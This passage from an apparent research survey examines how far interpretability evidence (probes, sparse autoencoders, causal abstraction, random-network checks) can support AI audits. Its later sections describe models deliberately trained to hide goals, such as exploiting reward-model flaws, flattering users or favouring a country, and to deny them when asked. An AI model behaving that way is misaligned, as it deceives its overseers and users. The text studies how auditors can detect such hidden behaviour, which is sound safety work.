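If removing the direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction probably matters, although the edit may have removed other information along with the property. If the behaviour stays the same, the direction could still matter, because the model may have a backup mechanism. Another option is to patch in the direction's value from another prompt, but this has the problems that Makelov and colleagues found for learned directions.

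A direction that predicts a property well can be a poor way to control it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four language models write about topics such as chess and coffee by adding probe directions to their activations. The results varied widely between topics and models. Directions derived from the models' output matrices worked better, perhaps because the probes had learned spurious correlations. Stronger edits often made the text less coherent than text produced by asking for the topic in the prompt.

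## Sparse autoencoders: recovery theorems and whether real models meet their conditions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can detect only properties that someone has already thought of and labelled. Auditors therefore hope that an SAE will list a model's concepts, including ones nobody thought to look for. To trust the list, they need reason to believe that the SAE recovers the concepts the model uses. Several theorems prove some form of recovery, but nobody has shown that a language model meets all the conditions of any of them.

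An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, a long list of strengths that are nearly all zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(W(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

Training sets W, D and b. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, usually of length one, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. One common version minimises the average of

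‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

A larger λ gives sparser codes, but it also makes the strengths too small. For example, if an activation consists of a single direction with a strength of 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the code gives that direction a strength of 0.9. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 numbers. Each dictionary had 4,096 directions, and each code used 40 of them.

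On any set of activations, a researcher can measure an SAE's reconstruction error and number of active directions exactly. They can also easily feed the reconstruction ĥ back into the model and measure how much its predictions get worse. But people usually want to claim that the directions are the model's concepts, and an SAE can score well on all three measures without that being true.

### One activation, two exact codes

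Suppose activations have two numbers, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) then has two exact codes:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2

Each code uses two directions and has no reconstruction error. If the three directions stand for French, legal language and French legal language, an auditor checking for the legal-language direction would find it active in one code and inactive in the other.

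The sparsity penalty breaks the tie in favour of the second code, whose strengths add up to about 2.41, compared with 3 for the first. But a lower total isn't evidence that the model works that way. Every training run with the same penalty would favour the same code, so the runs could all agree even if the model really computes with French and legal language separately. Disagreement between runs is more informative, because two SAEs that give incompatible accounts of a mechanism can't both be right.

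### When a sparse code is unique

The classical condition for a unique code is the restricted isometry property, which requires decoding to roughly preserve length. For some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

must hold for every z with at most 2k active directions. Suppose two codes with k active directions each produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and decodes to zero, so the left-hand inequality forces the difference itself to be zero, and the codes are identical. In the French example the difference is (1, 1, −√2), which has a squared length of 4 but decodes to zero, so the condition fails.

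Checking the condition on a real dictionary is infeasible because 4,096 directions form about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 directions, and even more sets of 80.

Nelson and colleagues prove that learning the same dictionary every time does not guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that meets the same limit on reconstruction error but activates different directions on some inputs. The construction resembles the French example, with four directions in one plane, where either of two pairs can describe any point. The dictionary is a deliberately extreme case, since all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions. The theorem shows that codes can be unstable in this way, but it does not show that trained SAEs have unstable codes.

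Their positive result replaces the classical condition with a weaker one that researchers can estimate from data. Decoding has to roughly preserve length only for sets of directions that are active on either of two actual inputs. Under this and several other assumptions, two SAEs trained separately on the same data must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from the order and signs of the directions. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

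After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help them formalise the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. They discovered that one assumption was too weak for the proof to work, and replaced it. The repaired theorem has six assumptions:

| What both SAEs must satisfy | Evidence on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| Decoding roughly preserves length for the sets of directions that occur. | Partial. Nelson and colleagues measured the average deviation, but the theorem limits the largest. |
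| For each direction, some two inputs have that direction in common and no other. Any two directions can also occur on inputs that share none. | No reported measurement. |
| Codes that use the same k directions vary in all k dimensions. | An informal argument that exceptions would be pathological. |
| The reconstruction error is below a small limit on every input. | The assumption fails by a wide margin. |
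| Activations have a maximum length. | True, because the researchers rescale every activation to length one. |
| The strengths are the best possible ones for the chosen directions. | No reported measurement. |

The limit on the reconstruction error is

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

where α falls from 1 to 0 as δ rises from 0 to 1, and ζ measures how varied the codes are. For activations of length one, ζ can't be much above 1. Even if every constant takes its best possible value, the limit for k = 40 is about 0.7% of the activation's length. The TopK SAEs had an average squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to about 41% of the length. The value of ζ that the repaired proof supplies is far smaller than 1 and brings the limit below 10⁻³³. Constants in proofs like this are often much stricter than necessary, so SAEs might be stable with larger errors. But as it stands, the theorem guarantees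 nothing about these SAEs.

The TopK SAEs may also violate the length condition, even though they appear to meet it. Their average squared deviation was 0.183, so a typical deviation was about 0.43. With 80 directions in a set, some deviations could still exceed 1, which the theorem doesn't allow.

### What changes when the seed changes

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on the same kind of Pythia-160M data, matched their directions as well as possible, and compared which were active on each input. Overlap here is the number of active directions two SAEs share, divided by the number active in either.

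| Type of SAE | Squared error | Deviation from the length condition | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.40 |
| Allows negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises deviations from the length condition | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.53 |
| Also has a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 active directions match. Allowing negative strengths raises the number of matches to about 31. Without negative strengths, a dictionary often needs separate directions for a concept and its opposite.

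The other two changes followed the theory more closely but did worse. Penalising deviations from the length condition brought the dictionary closer to meeting it but lowered the overlap. The more powerful encoder had the smallest reconstruction error and the least overlap. On synthetic data generated from a known dictionary of random directions, the same encoder had almost no error and an overlap of 0.997, so the theory works when its conditions nearly hold. Nelson and colleagues suspect that on real activations, training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution.

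Stability also had little relation to usefulness, measured by how well a few SAE directions predict labelled concepts. All four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on this test, and the ordinary TopK SAE scored highest. A good score therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same directions.

In an audit, a feature from a single SAE may partly reflect the training seed. Training a few more SAEs with different seeds would reveal this, and for small models would take modest compute. Nelson and colleagues say that even a stable result would not show that an SAE had found the true concepts, or that it would stay stable on other kinds of data.

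### Theorems about the true features

Proving anything about true features requires an assumption about how they produce activations. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that an activation is a fixed linear mixture of true features, each active independently with the same probability. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover these features.

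In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite features mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Its reconstruction is perfect, but it gives the second feature, which is actually the strongest, a lower strength than the first, and it misses the third. True strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation, so no method could distinguish the two cases from that activation alone.

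Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover all features when they are so rare that two are almost never active together, provided that no two feature directions are less than 90° apart. A space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n such directions, so under this condition Pythia-160M's activations could hold at most 1,536 features, fewer than the 4,096 directions in the SAE dictionaries. The pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition* does not meet the condition either, since its neighbouring directions are 72° apart.

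Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique in this limit, but a small example contradicts this for SAEs that use ReLU and have no sparsity penalty. Suppose the true features point right, left, up and down in a plane. An SAE with four diagonal directions also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it describes "right" as two diagonal features with strengths of 0.71 each. A sparsity penalty would favour the true directions, because the two diagonal strengths add up to 1.41, while the single true feature has a strength of 1.

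*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging result. It treats an activation as a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. For example, when a model predicts the word "burglary", its activation might combine "muddy footprint" with "broken window". The paper introduces a training algorithm that adjusts each SAE neuron's bias until the neuron is active about as often as it should be, and proves that the algorithm recovers every true feature if the data have this form and some further conditions hold.

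The proof covers a simplified algorithm, but Chen and colleagues ran a more elaborate variant on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. This variant found more consistent features across runs than TopK SAEs did. That is evidence of stability, but the features can't be compared with the true ones, which are unknown. The finding that allowing negative strengths made SAEs on Pythia-160M more stable also casts some doubt on the proof's assumption that strengths are non-negative.

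Both theories assume that concepts correspond to directions that add together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives reasons to doubt this. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. Steering can push a model into states that no natural input produces, so these experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary activations, which the recovery theorems describe. They are stronger evidence against assuming that amplifying an SAE direction just produces more of the same concept.

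### Knockoffs: limiting false discoveries

Statistics offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the dictionary being right. Among thousands of SAE features, some will seem to track a label such as positive sentiment by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, filters them using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. The copies imitate how the real features vary together, but add no information about the label. The test has four steps:

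1. Take the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features in Pythia-70M, and record their strengths on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.
2. Generate a knockoff of each feature.
3. Train one classifier on all 1,024 features and knockoffs. For each feature, compute its score W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 10%. Keep the features with W ≥ t.

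This works because a feature that adds no information about the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. We can therefore estimate how many large wins were luck by counting the large losses. In Enkhbayar's experiment, 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have lost by at least the margin needed to pass.

The theorem limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. This limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share in a particular set may be higher. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in suggesting that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false.

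The theorem also requires knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates their distribution with bell curves, which fit SAE features poorly. For example, one of the 129 features is active on only 5% of the sentences and zero on the rest, but a bell-curve knockoff is almost never exactly zero. The 10% limit may still hold approximately, but nobody has proved it for these features.

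Enkhbayar interprets the 383 features that failed as noise or spurious correlations. They could also have failed because there was too little data, because another feature carried the same information, or because they represent something other than sentiment, such as car chases. Knockoffs limit false discoveries, but an auditor who reports finding no deception feature needs a limit on missed features. Testing only the most active features would probably exclude rare ones before the test began.

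### What a feature's description leaves out

A dictionary direction is a list of numbers, and a person or another model has to describe what it means. No recovery theorem covers this step. Readable descriptions don't prove much by themselves, because even SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce features that seem interpretable.

One can test a description by using it to make predictions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same tests would work for SAE directions. Given only a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the comparison was random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the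 repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. If a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado, the description "American states" would do almost as well as "Colorado", because random passages rarely mention any state. Passages about Utah would expose the difference. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also has a rare second role involving tornadoes, and a description that left it out would lose very little accuracy. This is a problem for an auditor looking for a backdoor, because a backdoor is also a rare role.

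Descriptions of what activates a feature can also miss what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password cracker John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

### The return to neurons

In 2023 the case for SAEs over neurons looked strong. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a blinded human rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14.

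In sharp contrast, Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately). Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis, but acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three.

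Some other evidence doesn't depend on judging meanings. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of their Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This may not be typical, since inneratom-ai found that Gemma 3 models must keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons to keep the rise in loss that small. In Anthropic's November study, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

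Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features for formal guarantees. A neuron's output direction is a column of the model's own weights, so two analysts always start with the same list, with no random seed and no reconstruction error. Descriptions of what each neuron means are still heuristic and open to interpretation. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons are about as sparse as SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for accepting an SAE's errors.

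The neuron findings apply to MLP layers, but many SAEs, including the one in the knockoff experiment, read the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts superposition in the residual stream, which needs much more compression, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, there is still a reason to train SAEs on the residual stream, but all the doubts about whether they recover the true features remain.

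SAEs haven't shown much advantage in practical comparisons. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and on the basic task no method that edits activations beat prompting. A later reply argues that SAEs can outperform the simple baselines. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons, which need no extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

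### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of SAEs is that they suggest things to test. A June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them "a valuable tool", and an SAE can be valuable without having found the model's true concepts. Suppose a direction is active on replies in which a model praises code that it has just failed to fix. An auditor can then write new prompts, label the replies, train a probe on them, and patch the direction to see whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour is real, those tests provide the evidence, so it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same direction. Even the ambiguous codes for (2, 1) would be useful here, since either one could lead an auditor to the French legal texts.

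This defence works only for concepts the SAE finds, because the auditor has no lead to follow up when a concept is missing from the dictionary. Training more SAEs with different seeds may turn up more features, but it won't reveal a concept that every run merges into a broader direction.

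## Testing methods on random networks and on models with known answers

Researchers can still have reason to trust a method without a theorem if it has worked well on networks where they knew the answer in advance. The method should find nothing in a network that has learned nothing, and it should detect any mechanism or behaviour that someone has planted. Several popular methods do badly on the first test, although building a network that contains nothing is hard.

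### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of tests. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and if an analyst tests 10,000 regions of pure noise at the 5% level without that correction, about 500 will appear significant.

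*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI interpretability has similar problems, and lists plausible-looking results that attribution, probes, SAEs and causal methods have produced on random networks. In an early example from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and found that the maps could still look convincing. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the classifier has learned.

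The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. A researcher runs the same method on B copies of the network with random weights, scores every result in the same way, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, using 20 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed in the middle layers, although they beat the random copies by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

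With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. A standard correction for testing 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

A random network also differs from a dead salmon in that it carries information about its input. The salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, so every discovery was false. A random language model still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different, fixed embeddings, and its layers pass on much of that difference, so a probe can learn from labelled examples which is which. "Sentiment is decodable from this layer" is therefore true of the random network too. The test doesn't support the further claim that training taught BERT to represent sentiment, which is needed to explain the model but not to monitor it.

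Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe does better than chance. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them tests whether those layers add anything. The final layers of Pythia-160M passed this second test in an experiment on predicting the coordinates of places from their names.

### SAEs with random parts

The same issue explains a result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the words highlighted in a text fit each description. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained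 ones. In a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that the SAEs had found features tied to particular tokens. In an ordinary random network each token keeps a fixed embedding, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". The description "the word Tuesday" is correct and predicts the feature's activity perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues measured how closely features were tied to particular tokens using the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if one token accounts for all of it and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as features became less tied to particular words. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise. Adding this fairly simple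 measurement reveals a difference that the usual score does not detect.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random starting values, or let the directions move only a limited distance. They then compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on four standard measures:

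| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the baselines is an SAE in which each direction can move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to the starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, activations in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in the study, have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given concept would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it. So this SAE can still learn a great deal. Its scores show that an SAE can do well on all four measures while its directions stay close to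 random ones, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

To explain what a network computes, and not only which parts matter, researchers often use causal abstraction. This is the claim that the network implements a particular simpler algorithm, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activation in the network.

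Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with one intermediate variable. The variable records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave") or ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave"). The algorithm outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. A single test works like this:

1. Take a base sentence with the pattern ABBA, such as the usual one about Mary and John, and a source sentence with the pattern ABAB, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to".
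2. In the algorithm, replace the base sentence's pattern with the source sentence's. The output changes from "Mary" to "John".
3. In the network, run the base sentence but replace the part of the activation that supposedly stores the pattern with its value from the source sentence.
4. Count the swap as a success if the network also outputs "John".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. The test is activation patching with a definite prediction for every patch, so it is much more demanding than checking whether the output changes.

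The pattern probably isn't stored in a few neurons of its own. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and apply φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the dispute over misleading directions, normally restricts φ to rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without it the test becomes trivial. Their theorem has five premises:

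| Premise | How plausible is it? |
|---|---|
| One could list all possible inputs in a sequence, even if the sequence never ends. | True of text. |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. | Almost certainly true of a transformer with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding. |
| At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output. | It can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice. |
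| The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit. | Likely for most reasonable algorithms and large networks. |
| The network solves the task. | Anyone can test this. |

If all five hold, there is an alignment map for which every swap succeeds. In outline, the map is a lookup table that performs the computation the test is supposed to attribute to the network. Because every prompt has its own activation, φ can give each activation a unique two-part code. Swapping the first part creates a new code that identifies both the base prompt and the source prompt. φ⁻¹ can then send this code to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts, which exists by the third premise.

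The theorem's fifth premise limits it to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so the summary people sometimes give, "any network implements any algorithm", is a little too strong. The premise also excludes random networks, so the evidence about those is experimental. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as alignment maps for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the Mary-and-John task only after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, nearly all swaps succeeded both before training began and throughout it. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

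The result is less alarming for two reasons. First, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data, so the map had apparently memorised names. Second, even when a map exists, it may be very hard to find. For one algorithm on a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, accuracy stayed at around 50% even with a complex map, probably because the map was still too small.

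### Should the maps be restricted?

Philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem to that debate in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, since the map gives someone a way to control the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains anything. In their view, a good explanation has to help predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

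Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way (both pairs the same, or both different). If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, that method should also work for arrows the child has never seen in the test. An explanation with a contrived map gives no reason to expect success on new cases. Geiger and colleagues therefore want to restrict the maps when the aim is to predict new behaviour, and they consider linear maps a partly justified choice. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would do on variants of a task. The failure on unfamiliar names fits their view well.

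But linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that if the inputs are separated clearly enough, a linear map can join a direction that separates them to an unrelated direction that controls the output. A rotation can do the same under stricter conditions.

Suppose a model's activation is (g, n), where g is the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and n controls the verb. Later layers ignore g and produce "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. The linear map (g, n) → (g, n − g) turns the activation for "man", (−1, −1), into (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the one from "woman" gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives (1, 1), so the model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The reverse swap, from "man" into "woman", leaves the verb singular.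 Both results agree with the algorithm "men take singular verbs and women take plural ones", which the model doesn't follow, since without the swaps it uses "is" for both subjects.

Sutter and colleagues found a map like this in Pythia-1B. That algorithm is implausible anyway, so their second case is more worrying. It uses a hypothesis from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) that models adding two-digit numbers keep track of whether to carry a one. If so, swapping the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swap did not work reliably with rotations, but it did with a slightly more flexible linear map.

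Further checks suggest that this map is also misleading. Removing the two dimensions it uses lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a backup mechanism could explain the small drop. They also found that similar maps could use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is harder to explain away. Finally, they propose a geometric check that compares the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two lined up for ordinary subject-verb agreement but were at right angles in both misleading cases.

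### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation of the same network can also get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output without error. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways, all consistent with the activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

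These explanations can't all describe the same computation. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1. The intermediate results differ, so predicting the effect of damaging a neuron requires knowing which description is right.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise in the experiment, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but larger hidden layers increased it, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results don't prove that language models have the same problem, but Mahale's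 disagreeing circuits in GPT-2 small make that possibility hard to dismiss.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are fine as long as each predicts and controls the behaviour. This is reasonable for inputs like those in the tests. On other inputs, the explanations may predict different behaviour, and those inputs matter most to an auditor looking for rare failures.

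### Networks with planted circuits and features

Researchers need networks with known answers to measure how often a method misses something. Tracr, a compiler, turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so its users know which part computes what. Two compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, which is some evidence that the tests don't reject correct circuits. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed on them only for that reason.

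InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to contain chosen circuits. Training required that swapping a component inside the circuit have the effect predicted by the circuit's algorithm, and that swapping any other component have no effect. Causal abstraction uses the same kind of test, but InterpBench avoids the lookup-table problem because the researchers assign each variable a location before training instead of fitting a flexible map afterwards.

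MIB uses ordinary language models, which are more realistic, but their mechanisms are less certain. Among methods for locating variables, DAS did best and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. The carry-one case shows the risk in such a comparison. If the model doesn't use the proposed variable, a more flexible method can build a misleading map and outscore a method that correctly finds nothing.

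Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, neither of which is known for a real model. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that chooses the strongest activations across a whole batch of examples, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

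In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, whose features probably aren't random independent directions. But an auditor has little reason to expect better recall for a rare backdoor in a real model, where the dictionary size and sparsity are guesses.

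### Models with something to hide

Auditors usually want to know whether a model has an undisclosed goal or habit, and rarely look for a particular circuit. Researchers can simulate this task by training a goal or habit into a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI outputs, and to conceal this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

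SAEs helped, but the successful teams also had the training data, so we can't tell from the contest how much of their success came from looking inside the model and how much came from reading what it was trained on. Four teams and one model are also far too few to estimate an error rate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, made up of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and does not reveal it when asked directly. An AI agent does the auditing, so researchers can change its tools and compare them on the same models, which human teams could hardly do at this scale.

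The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under audit. This approach needs no access to weights or activations, so it is the natural baseline for any interpretability tool. If a tool that uses activations finds fewer behaviours than a good set of prompts, an auditor should start with the prompts. The interpretability tool could still be worth using if it finds behaviours that the prompts miss.

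Even 56 models give only a rough estimate of recall. Suppose an auditor identified the behaviour in every one. If the models counted as 56 independent cases, the upper bound on the true miss rate would be about 5%, with 95% confidence. But if success depended entirely on which of the 14 behaviours a model had, only 14 cases would be independent, and the bound would be about 19%.

### Models that describe activations in words

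Barez and colleagues cover two of the newer methods that ask a language model what an activation means. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the same model describe the activation's content. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. An auditor could then ask, in plain English, whether the model under audit is pursuing a goal it hasn't mentioned.

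No theorem relates the describer's answer to what the activation contains, and an activation has no single correct English description. Tests on models with known secrets are therefore almost the only evidence that could justify trusting the answers, and such tests are easy to get wrong. For example, if the prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate and the describer reports that the model is imitating a pirate, the describer may only have recovered the words of the prompt. Another language model could have given the same answer after reading the prompt.

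A better test uses a model that has learned a secret in training, with prompts that don't reveal it. The describer and a second language model that sees only the prompts and replies should answer the same questions. Only the describer's advantage over the second model is evidence that reading activations helps. The describer should also be tested on activations from a random network. It could correctly name some of the words in the prompt, since a random network preserves them, but any plans or goals it reports are made up.

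### Does a measured error rate transfer?

Applying the recall measured on test models to a new model also requires assuming that a behaviour that arose in ordinary training is about as easy to find as the planted ones. The test itself provides little evidence for this assumption.

Planted behaviours could be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short period of extra training on narrow data, which may leave an unusually clear trace. Some tools also rely on comparing the model with its version from before that training, and that comparison isn't available for a behaviour that arose earlier. On the other hand, the *AuditBench* models were trained not to confess, while a model might not conceal a behaviour that arose by accident. Researchers can also plant only the behaviours they think of.

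*AuditBench* also provides the best direct evidence on this premise. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing success varied greatly with how the behaviour was planted. Behaviours were easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours even harder to find. If success changes this much between two artificial methods, it could easily change again for ordinary training. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested similarly worked much better on lies requested by a prompt than on lies learned in training.

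Auditors can calculate how much their estimate of recall depends on the premise. If half of the hidden behaviours they might meet resemble the planted ones, and nothing is known about the other half, a recall of 90% on test models implies an overall recall of anywhere from 45% to 95%. Auditors can narrow that range somewhat by developing a tool on models from several planting methods and testing it on models from another. High recall on the new method is evidence that the tool transfers, but ordinary training may differ from all the planting methods more than they differ from one another.

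## What an audit or safety case can claim from each kind of evidence

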